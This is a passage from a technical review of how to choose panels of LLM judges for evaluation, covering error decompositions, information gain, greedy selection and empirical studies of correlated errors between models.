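(panel's error)² = average of (member's error)² − average of (member's score − panel's score)²

The last term is the ambiguity, or diversity. The identity follows from writing each member's error as the panel's error plus the member's distance from the panel, then squaring and averaging. The cross term vanishes because distances from an average sum to zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for weighted averages.

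If the reference score is 5 and three judges give 3, 6 and 9, the panel's score is their mean, 6. The judges' squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their squared distances from the panel's score are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. This second average is the diversity term, and subtracting it from the first gives 1, the panel's squared error. Since the diversity term can't be negative, an averaging panel's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members.

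But this doesn't mean an evaluator should maximise disagreement. If the third judge gives 12 instead of 9, diversity rises from 6 to 14, but the average squared error rises from 7 to 18, so the panel's squared error rises from 1 to 4. A judge far from the others adds to both terms, and the identity alone doesn't determine which grows more.

Removing a member is a better way to measure its value. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which studies panels of AI forecasters, ranks each model by how much worse the best team becomes without it. In an averaging panel, dropping a member helps if 2k × g is greater than v + (2k − 1)E, where g is the member's overlap with the whole panel, itself included. In the earlier panel of nine judges with three close relatives, dropping one relative lowers the panel's error from 0.178 to 0.153, even though all nine judges are equally accurate,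 each with an error of 1.

According to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), the decomposition also holds for squared error only if the panel averages its scores. For classification, *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) finds no straightforward relationship between diversity and performance, and a panel can even do worse than its average member. Suppose three judges label five responses. A and B are wrong on the first, B and C on the second, A and C on the third, and everyone is right on the other two. Each judge is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40%. An evaluator who plans to use a majority vote therefore can't use disagreement as a stand-in for quality.

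### Measuring what a new vote adds

Turkmen and colleagues use mutual information for yes-or-no labels. It measures, in bits, how much the panel's votes reduce uncertainty about the true label. If half the responses are harmful, the uncertainty about each response's label is one bit before the panel votes.

They first prove that top-k selection is optimal when judges err independently and each is right more than half the time. The proof shows that adding noise to a stronger judge's votes can imitate a weaker judge. For example, if a judge is wrong 10% of the time and one in eight of its votes is flipped at random, it behaves exactly like a judge that is wrong 20% of the time. Random flipping can't add information, so a panel gains nothing by replacing the stronger judge with the weaker one. If top-k selection fails in practice, the cause is therefore correlated errors.

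For correlated judges, they split the information that a new judge adds into parts:

gain = accuracy − redundancy + error dependence

Accuracy is how much the new judge's vote alone reveals about the true label. Redundancy is how much the panel's votes already reveal about the new vote. Error dependence is how much the panel's errors reveal about the new judge's errors. The plus sign before error dependence does not mean that shared mistakes are good, as a calculation for two judges who are each right 70% of the time shows.

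| Error correlation | Accuracy | Redundancy | Error dependence | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.150 |
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.119 | 0.186 | 0.111 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0 |

As the judges' errors become more positively correlated, redundancy rises faster than error dependence, so the gain falls, reaching zero when the new judge is an exact copy of the old one. Error dependence boosts the gain when the correlation is negative, because the new judge tends to be right where the old one is wrong. A rule that uses only accuracy and redundancy would rate the second judge in the third row at −0.067 bits, even though that judge adds information. Such a rule penalises agreement too heavily and tends to select weak judges.

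The three-part formula assumes that judges err equally often on harmful and safe responses. Safety judges often don't. A lenient judge, for example, misses violations but raises few false alarms. Turkmen and colleagues include a fourth term for this difference, and in practice they estimate the whole gain directly from the data.

A bigger difficulty is that information is useful only if the evaluator can extract it. The theory assumes the best possible pooling rule, which gives each pattern of votes the label that was more common for that pattern in the calibration data. Under this rule, a judge that is wrong 90% of the time is as valuable as one that is right 90% of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its votes. In a majority vote, the same judge would push the panel toward the wrong label 90% of the time. The rule also needs a lot of data. Nine judges can produce 512 patterns of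 votes, so a calibration set of 300 items would leave at least 212 of them unseen.

Correlated errors limit a panel's accuracy even with ideal pooling. Turkmen and colleagues model errors as coming from a hidden score that is partly shared between judges. If each judge is right with probability α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the panel's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ) as the panel grows, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For judges who are right 70% of the time and whose actual errors have a correlation of 0.4, ρ is about 0.61 and the error rate levels off at about 25%. The beta-binomial model gives almost the same limit.

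### Greedy selection for coverage

Finding the best panel of a given size can require checking every combination. A greedy search takes much less computation because it repeatedly adds the candidate that most improves the current panel. Choosing five members from 32 candidates this way takes 150 comparisons, while an exhaustive search would check all 201,376 possible panels.

Greedy search has a well-known guarantee for coverage problems, such as choosing k attackers that together find as many different failures as possible. It always finds at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. The gap at each step is the difference between that total and the number of failures found so far. The best k attackers would together close the gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k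 of the previous gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best total, which is always below 1/e.

Greedy search can miss the best pair. Suppose one attacker finds failures 1 to 5, another finds 6 to 10, and a third finds 3 to 8. The first two together find all ten. Greedy search starts with the third because it finds the most, six, and either of the others then adds only two, for a total of eight. That is 80% of the best pair's total, above the guaranteed 75% for a pair.

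The guarantee assumes that the only limit is on the number of members. It also requires that adding a member never lowers the total and that a member adds no more to a large panel than to a smaller panel within it. Coverage meets both requirements, but panel accuracy often doesn't. Adding the erratic judge makes an averaging panel worse, which violates the first requirement. Majority voting violates the second, because a third judge can add more than the second did. With independent judges who are right 70% of the time, adding a second judge leaves accuracy at 70% if ties go to a coin flip, and adding a third raises it to 78.4%.

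Turkmen and colleagues add judges greedily by information gain. Their guarantee applies to the information the votes would give if the evaluator also knew each item's hidden difficulty, and it assumes that judges err independently given that difficulty and the true label. Evaluators don't know the difficulty, so the votes actually give them less information. The proof also doesn't bound the panel's error rate.

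Coverage also doesn't account for false alarms. A judge that flags every response covers every violation, so greedy search would choose it first. The method works better for choosing attackers, as long as someone checks that each reported failure is real.

### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known argument for choosing diverse members is a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. They concluded that a group of randomly chosen problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. In their model, solvers search a finite set of solutions for the best one. Group members take turns, each improving the current solution or leaving it alone, until nobody can improve it further.

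*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, ordered from worst to best. The best solver can move from a to b and from c to d, but gets stuck at b. A weaker solver can move from b to c. Together they always reach d, while any number of copies of the best solver would still get stuck at b.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that every solver gets stuck somewhere, and that for any solution short of the best one, some solver in the pool can improve it. It also assumes that the pool has a single best solver and unlimited copies of every solver. The "best" group therefore consists of copies of that one solver, while the random group is large enough to include every solver it needs. Hong and Page presented their result as a reason to prefer 20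 random applicants to the 20 highest scorers out of 1,000. Romaniega objects that they proved a different comparison, since the 20 highest scorers are 20 different people rather than copies of one.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson had already shown in 2014 that the theorem was false as stated, because it needs every solution to have a different value. If two solutions are equally good, solvers can keep switching between them and never reach the best one. Adding that assumption repairs the theorem, but she also thought the theorem was trivial, with "no mathematical interest and little content", because the assumptions almost contain the conclusion. Romaniega agrees, and uses a similar model, in which members can block each other's changes, to prove an opposite theorem where ability beats diversity.

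Defenders have mainly addressed Hong and Page's computer simulations, where random groups also did well. Thompson had attributed that success to randomness, but in 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer argued that diversity explained it better. Singer's point is worth taking seriously when choosing a panel, because a random draw helps only when it produces members with different weaknesses. An evaluator who can identify those weaknesses may be able to do better than chance.

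Hong and Page's result applies quite well to attackers. If evaluators can verify each success, a useless attacker costs money but can't undo the failures that others found. The result applies poorly to judges, because it assumes solvers who always recognise an improvement. A judge panel can't do that, and two judges who are wrong will outvote one who is right.

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, calculate how good a selector must be for a diverse team of LLMs to beat the best single model. In their setup, each LLM writes an answer and the selector keeps one. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers, O the quality if the selector always picked the best answer, and B the quality of the best model working alone. The team beats that model only if the selector captures more than (B − M)/(O − M) of the gap between M and O. If B is 80, M is 70 and O is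 90, it has to capture more than half. They assume that quality rises linearly with the selector's skill, so the exact threshold is only a guide. Still, the result shows why the same diverse team can be better or worse than one strong model, depending on how its final answer is selected.

### Why the winning panel looks too good

The theory so far assumes that the evaluator knows every error and correlation exactly. In practice, the evaluator estimates them from a calibration set, and any panel's score on that set is partly luck. An evaluator who compares many panels and keeps the highest scorer therefore tends to pick one that was lucky as well as good, an effect called selection noise.

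Suppose 1,000 candidate panels are all right exactly 80% of the time, and the evaluator scores them on 200 labelled responses. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.83 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the highest would be about 3.24 standard errors above the true accuracy, and the winner would appear to be right 89% of the time. Real panels share judges and responses, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, only a fifth of the variance differs between panels, which gives a standard deviation of 2.83 × √0.2, or 1.26 points. The winner then appears to be right about 84% of the time, a gain of four points that comes only from picking the highest score among equally accurate panels.

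Now suppose the panels' true accuracies do differ, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 1 point. The observed differences combine this true variance of 1 with a noise variance of 1.6, so the winner's apparent lead over the average is 3.24 × √2.6, or 5.2 points. On average, only 1/2.6 of that lead, or 2.0 points, is real. Choosing the winner still helps, but the evaluator would expect 85% accuracy and get 82%.

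Trying fewer panels reduces the inflation only slowly. The multiplier is about 4.4 for 100,000 candidates, 3.24 for 1,000, and still 1.54 for ten. A larger calibration set helps more reliably, since four times as many responses halve the noise. Chance also has less effect on simple rules. Top-k selection from 32 models compares 32 accuracies, while the marginal test also uses 496 pairwise products, each with its own sampling error. A randomly drawn panel has no inflation because it wasn't chosen for its score.

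Li and colleagues compared all 201,376 panels of five and 3,365,856 panels of seven from their pool of 32 judges, using 1,000 items per task. They caution that they selected and scored the panels on the same items. They also ranked randomly sampled panels by how varied their members' errors were, once on each half of the items. On one language-inference task, the two rankings correlated at 0.91 or higher at every panel size they report. On another, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.55, so a panel that ranked highly on one half could easily be average on the other.

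The standard remedy is to choose the panel on one set of labelled responses and measure its accuracy on another. An evaluator with 400 labels could use 200 for each. If the evaluator then switches to the runner-up because it scores better on the second set, selection noise affects that score too, and a fair estimate would need a third set.

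## How often language models make the same mistakes

The benefit of adding or swapping panel members depends on how often the candidate models get the same cases wrong. Researchers have measured this mainly on exam-style questions, which have answer keys and have already been used to test hundreds of models for public leaderboards.

### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using data from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. If models picked wrong answers at random, the rates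 would be 12.7% and 33.3%.

When two models are both wrong, they can easily choose the same answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Measuring this agreement is also of little use for judges that answer only "safe" or "harmful", since two such judges always agree when both are wrong. For them, the important measure is how often both are wrong on the same item.

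The correlation between two models' errors can be estimated from other figures in the paper. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different developers choose the same answer on about 69% of all questions, and on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. If e is the share that at least one gets wrong, then 1 − e + 0.24e = 0.69, so e is about 41%. They therefore give the same wrong answer on about 10% of all questions. Since they match on 60% of the questions they both miss, they must both be wrong on about 16%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 8%, so the error correlation is about 0.40. The same steps give about 0.45 for Hugging Face. With correlations this high, even an unlimited panel of typical members would have no more than about 2.5 effective votes.

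Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10, a task closer to what a judge does. The errors of a typical pair of models from different developers had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any quirk in the human rating counts as an error that all 20 models share.

A regression over all pairs of models shows which ones make the same mistakes. The first two columns below give the change in how often two models choose the same wrong answer, and the third gives the change in error correlation.

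| What the two models have in common | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | not available | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

On HELM, when two models are both accurate, this increases the similarity of their errors about six times as much as having the same developer does. This is a problem for panels made up of the k most accurate candidates, because those models tend to make the same mistakes.

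### Judges favour models that err as they do

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions even if they have nothing in common. An older measure, error consistency, therefore takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

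(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their own measure, CAPA, keeps this formula but changes what counts as agreement. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses a model's confidence in each option as well as its top choice. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is calculated as if each model spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. For example, on four-option questions, two models that give the right answer 70% probability on average would agree by chance 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 52% of the time. If they agree 64% of the time, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. With plain yes-or-no labels and equally accurate judges, CAPA equals the error correlation.

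The team then had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After controlling for the marked model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

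Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for all the others. Models weaker than the judge got credit for every mistake they shared with it, while stronger models lost credit wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. Scores were inflated most for models from the judge's own developer.

Choosing a judge from a different developer than the system under test is not a complete safeguard. If both the judge and the system fail to identify a dangerous interaction between two medicines, the judge will pass the system's bad advice even if different developers built them. Goel and colleagues caution that they found a correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it receives. Proving that similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way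 to do that.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Errors in the answer key could account for some of the trend, since accurate models that all give the true answer to a wrongly keyed question would appear to share a mistake.

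### Nine judges on the same thousand items

Kohli studied an actual panel of nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge classified 1,000 pairs of statements from the MNLI dataset by whether the first statement implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority view was the reference label.

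To measure the harm from shared errors, Kohli simulated a panel in which the same judges voted independently. Each simulated judge mixed up the labels as often as the real one did, with separate rates for items with low, moderate and high human disagreement. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of statement pairs (SNLI), a task of choosing the likelier of two hypotheses (AlphaNLI), and RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt.

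| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel falls short of the simulation by 7 to 22 points. The 22-point figure, for MNLI, probably overstates the problem, because annotators were narrowly divided on some of its reference labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent, but 36 of those 51 were in the third of items that people disagreed on most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. On RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, the shortfall was 6.8 points.

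Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Evaluators often save money by having people review only split verdicts, but with this panel, about one in eleven of the unreviewed verdicts would have been wrong.

Removing one judge raised accuracy on MNLI in six of the nine possible cases, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The largest gain came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, although four of the other judges made more errors. Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o often erred together, with pairwise correlations between 0.52 and 0.60, and dropping any one of the three weakened their joint vote. The effective number of votes barely reflects this, since it falls by 0.04 without Gemini, which is what the formula predicts for losing any typical member. Some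 of the 1.3-point gain is probably luck because it is the largest of nine results, and Kohli's 95% interval for it runs from 0.1 to 2.6.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature (the randomness of the models' output) left the panel with 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step gave slightly worse results, with effective votes falling to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli did not try giving the judges worked examples or different personas, either of which might do more to make their votes independent.

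Samples of ten human labels per item amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models did. The comparison favors the humans, though, because the majority human label was treated as the right answer.

### Does one model per family help?

Kohli found that limiting a panel to one model per developer, as is commonly advised, reduced its effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Kohli kept only the most accurate judge in each of the seven families, dropping GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout.

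Part of the fall in effective votes comes from having fewer judges. At the same average correlation, seven judges would have 2.09 effective votes, which is also the average over all 36 possible panels of seven. The rest comes from which two judges the rule removed. Removing Scout alone lowers the number of effective votes more than removing any other judge, and GPT-4o-mini ties for second. Without these two, the average correlation rises from 0.39 to about 0.44. The rule removed the weaker relatives, whose errors also differed most from the other judges' errors.

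Model family was a poor predictor of error correlation in this panel. On MNLI, same-family pairs had error correlations only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs (Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek) were all from different families. The difference was 0.109 on RewardBench, which is closer to what safety judges do. The panel's nine judges came from seven families and included only two same-family pairs, so these results are limited evidence about families in general.

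With more than 60,000 pairs of models from Hugging Face, Kim and colleagues can measure the effect of family much better. They find a clear effect, and sharing a base architecture matters slightly more than sharing a developer. On HELM the developer effect is clear but small, and on the résumés it isn't statistically significant. The two studies are compatible because related models do tend to make the same mistakes, but models from different developers share so many mistakes that avoiding related models doesn't reduce the overlap much.

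The case for the rule is stronger for near-copies. Two Llama models on HELM, one a version of the other that can also read images, chose the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Evaluators could identify that pair from a list of developers, but not Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong even though no public document connects them. Evaluators can use family to remove obvious duplicates before they have any labels. Once they have a calibration set, they should compare the models' errors and keep a second model from the same developer if its mistakes are different enough.

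### Can weights replace selection?

If panel members tend to make the same mistakes, an evaluator could keep them all but give some less weight. Kohli tried three ways of doing this. The Dawid–Skene method uses no human labels and alternates between guessing the true labels from the votes and estimating each judge's error rates from those guesses. The other two methods learn weights from labelled items. One uses each judge's accuracy, and the other uses the correlations between judges' errors. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained or lost against a simple majority vote.

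| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Weights from accuracy | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Weights from correlations | +0.4 | +0.7 | −2.5 | +1.4 |
| Best judge alone | −0.2 | +6.5 | +2.5 | +2.8 |
| Simulated independent panel | +22.0 | +14.0 | +7.6 | +6.8 |

The first two methods close at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. The correlation-based weights close about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but make the results worse on AlphaNLI, much as estimated weights did in Clemen and Winkler's economic forecasts.

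The table doesn't quite support Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome correlated errors. Using the best judge alone is also a weighting scheme, with all the weight on one member, and it closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The weights based on accuracy failed because the nine judges had similar accuracies and so got similar weights, which made the result almost a majority vote. On three of these four datasets, an evaluator with enough labels to find the best judge would have done better to use it alone than to reweight the panel. An evaluator without labels can't identify the best judge, and Dawid–Skene, the only one of the three methods that needs no labels, helped on one dataset out of four.

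*CARE* (2026) makes a more optimistic case for weighting. Its method assumes that hidden factors, such as a response's length or style, push many judges' scores in the same direction, and it tries to separate those factors from quality. For instance, if every judge favors long answers, a plain average will favor them too, but a method that detects the shared bias can correct for it. The paper reports that, with 11 to 20 judges, its method was more accurate than majority voting, averaging and two established statistical methods.

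Kohli cites a reduction in error of up to 25% for this method, but that figure measures something different from the 11%. On MNLI the panel is wrong 28% of the time, so cutting its errors by a quarter would gain 7 points, or about a third of the 22-point gap. Kohli argues that the method must face the same limit, because judges from the same family are barely more correlated than others. That argument is weak, because judges from different families can share a preference for long answers, and Kohli didn't run the method. A better reason for caution is that the judges in *CARE* were small, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges may have fewer surface biases of the kind the method can remove.

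*RoPoLL* addresses a different problem, a judge that occasionally returns a wildly wrong score. It replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. When each judge gives only one score, this is the ordinary median. The researchers replaced 30% of the individual scores from a three-judge panel with random extreme values. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average then had a typical error of about 1.45, compared with 1.18 for the geometric median. On clean data, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% higher than the average's.

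Real failures were much rarer than 30%. The judges' output was unreadable in 0.6% of cases on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed on a third of the items. The method takes little effort and protects against a broken judge, but not against errors that most of the panel shares. If two of three judges are too lenient in the same way, the median score will also be too lenient.

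### Open-ended answers and newer judges

Exam questions and inference tasks allow only a few answers, which may make models look more alike than they are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied open-ended writing instead. They gave 25 models 100 requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. To calculate how similar two responses were, with 1 as the maximum, they used a separate model to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

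Those numbers are hard to interpret. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that responses to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of responses that did express different ideas, 20 to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Nobody has yet collected human answers to the same requests for comparison.

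Models can write alike without making the same mistakes, so this debate matters less for judges than for panel members that write test prompts. But Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each response in a set. Judge models matched the human ratings less well where people's preferences differed, even among responses of similar overall quality. A safety panel might therefore be least reliable on content that people disagree about.

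Most of the models in these studies are at least a year old. Newer ones might have different weaknesses, but the best recent evidence suggests that even those with very different designs often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The tasks included grading essays and chatbot replies. On 84 mistakes that one decision model, Jev, had made with high confidence, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

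Those samples contain only the most confident mistakes, where overlap is greatest. Across all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges' overlap with Jev exceeded chance by 9 to 34 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Combining the judges' verdicts never produced a reliable gain over the best single judge. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated most of the same confident mistakes.

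Some of these errors may come from the judges' instructions. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower scores than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the instructions left out. If so, better instructions would reduce these errors more than different judges would.

Very little of this evidence comes from judges deciding whether a response is harmful, and errors could be less correlated on that task. Developers write their own rules about what their models should refuse, and GPT-4 Turbo and Command R had opposite biases about apologies. The two judges in *MHSafeEval* that agreed only about half the time can't have shared most of their errors, although at least one must have been wrong very often.

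An evaluator can measure how strongly the judges' errors correlate on a calibration set. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong on about a third of the items, so each made 60 to 100 errors. A safety judge that is wrong on 5% of responses would make only about 15 errors in 300, too few to show reliably which judges err together. The calibration set would need to be several times larger or contain more of the difficult cases.

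## Controlled comparisons: best, most different or random members

Picking the most accurate models usually works better than picking at random when the panel decides by majority vote, but it can do worse than random selection when the panel averages its members' labels. Picking the most different models, regardless of accuracy, has had mixed results. The best results so far come from starting with strong models and adding others that make different errors, even if they are weaker. Most of this evidence comes from language inference and question answering. The studies also use different baselines, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

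### Every panel from a pool of 32 judges

Li and colleagues ran the largest comparison. Their 32 judges came from ten developers and included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each judge labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI), and 100 people had labelled every item. A second pool of 32 judges, which included some different models, labelled 1,000 online comments as toxic or not.

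Before choosing any panels, they measured in three ways how much each whole pool was worth.

| Measure for all 32 judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Fit, in human annotators | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Variety, in human annotators | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

Effective votes count only right-or-wrong errors. The other two measures, fit and variety, are given as numbers of human annotators. A pool has a fit of 3 if its averaged labels come as close to the full human distribution as the averaged labels of three randomly chosen annotators. It has a variety of 3 if its errors are as varied, by the participation ratio, as those of three annotators. All three figures are lowest for toxicity, the task closest to safety labelling. On that task, 32 judges together matched the human distribution only about as well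 as one or two people.

They then scored every possible panel of five and of seven and compared each with the top-k panel, which was usually at least as accurate as a random one. With seven members, at most 577,093 of the 3,365,856 panels (17%) were more accurate than the top seven on any task. With five members on MNLI, only 109 of the 201,376 panels were more accurate than the top five.

Top-k was less varied than the median panel in all eight cases (four tasks at two sizes each), and in the worst case it ranked last for variety. In every case, some other panel was both more accurate and more varied. Accuracy and variety hardly conflicted, because at least 98.5% of the panels that were more accurate than top-k were also more varied.

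### What two replacements can do

Finding these improvements doesn't require searching millions of panels. Li and colleagues also tried replacing just one or two members of the top-k panel, which leaves fewer than 2% of all panels to check. In one version of this search, they looked for the most varied panel that was still more accurate than top-k, and in another they looked for the most accurate panel. Accuracy gains in the table are in percentage points.

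| Task | Panel size | Top-k accuracy | Searching for variety: accuracy | Searching for variety: variety | Searching for accuracy: accuracy | Searching for accuracy: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 5 | 73.3% | +0.80 | +27.6% | +1.00 | +10.8% |
| MNLI | 7 | 72.2% | +0.20 | +24.8% | +2.35 | +18.7% |
| SNLI | 5 | 86.9% | +0.25 | +56.0% | +1.50 | +40.6% |
| SNLI | 7 | 85.9% | +1.10 | +52.3% | +2.70 | +34.5% |
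| AlphaNLI | 5 | 93.8% | +0.20 | +43.9% | +0.80 | +23.8% |
| AlphaNLI | 7 | 93.9% | +0.10 | +43.0% | +0.70 | +38.2% |
| Toxicity | 5 | 68.5% | +0.30 | +51.6% | +1.40 | +32.6% |
| Toxicity | 7 | 68.6% | +0.10 | +41.9% | +0.80 | +26.0% |

The search for variety replaced judges ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. On SNLI, it dropped the most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and added the least accurate, DeepSeek V3.2. On MNLI, three of the top five judges were Moonshot's Kimi models. The search replaced one of them and a Qwen model with GPT-5.6 Terra (18th) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (24th).

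The new members also matched the human labels less closely, raising the average squared error of a panel's members by 2.8 to 32.2%. Yet the error of the panel's averaged labels fell by 10.1 to 24.9%. As in the test for adding a member, less overlap can outweigh more inaccuracy. On MNLI with five members, the new members' inaccuracy added 0.004 to the panel's squared error, while the reduced overlap lowered it by 0.040.

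Replacing one member at random would often have improved both accuracy and variety on SNLI, but rarely on MNLI. With seven members on SNLI, 118 of the 175 possible single replacements improved both, compared with 13 of 135 with five members on MNLI.

An evaluator can't reuse one good panel for every task, because the judges' accuracy rankings change. Grok 4.6, for example, was the least accurate of the 32 judges on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI.

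### Top-k against an average random panel

A full comparison with chance needs both the number of panels that beat top-k on accuracy and a measure of how well a typical random panel reproduces the human distribution. The second can be calculated from the published figures for the whole pool. On MNLI, a single judge's squared error averages about 0.434, and the product of two different judges' errors averages about 0.189. The expected squared error of a random panel of five is therefore 0.189 + (0.434 − 0.189)/5, or about 0.238.

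| Task | Panel size | Random, on average | Top-k | Top-k after the search for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 5 | 0.238 | 0.214 | 0.178 |
| MNLI | 7 | 0.224 | 0.207 | 0.182 |
| SNLI | 5 | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.104 |
| SNLI | 7 | 0.111 | 0.132 | 0.099 |
| AlphaNLI | 5 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| AlphaNLI | 7 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.050 |

Top-k has 8 to 10% less error than an average random panel on MNLI, but 12 to 18% more on SNLI. On AlphaNLI, it has slightly less error with five members and about the same with seven. The panels with replacements have less error than both in every row.

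The most accurate judges can fit people worse than a random draw of judges does, probably because they agree with each other too much. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose one label for an item and 40 choose another. Five accurate judges who all give the majority label reach the right verdict, but their average is 100% to 0%, with a squared error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If one of the five gives the minority label, the verdict stays the same, but the average becomes 80% to 20% and the error drops to 0.08. This difference matters to an evaluator who reports how contested a response is or averages labels into a harm score, but not to one who only needs verdicts.

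Li and colleagues ranked their candidates by accuracy, not by how closely each fitted the human distribution, so their results don't show whether a panel of the best-fitting judges would beat chance on SNLI. But they did search for the replacements that lowered the panel's error most. The resulting panels fitted at most 4% better than those from the search for variety, and the two searches chose the same panel in three of the eight cases.

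### How much of the gain is luck

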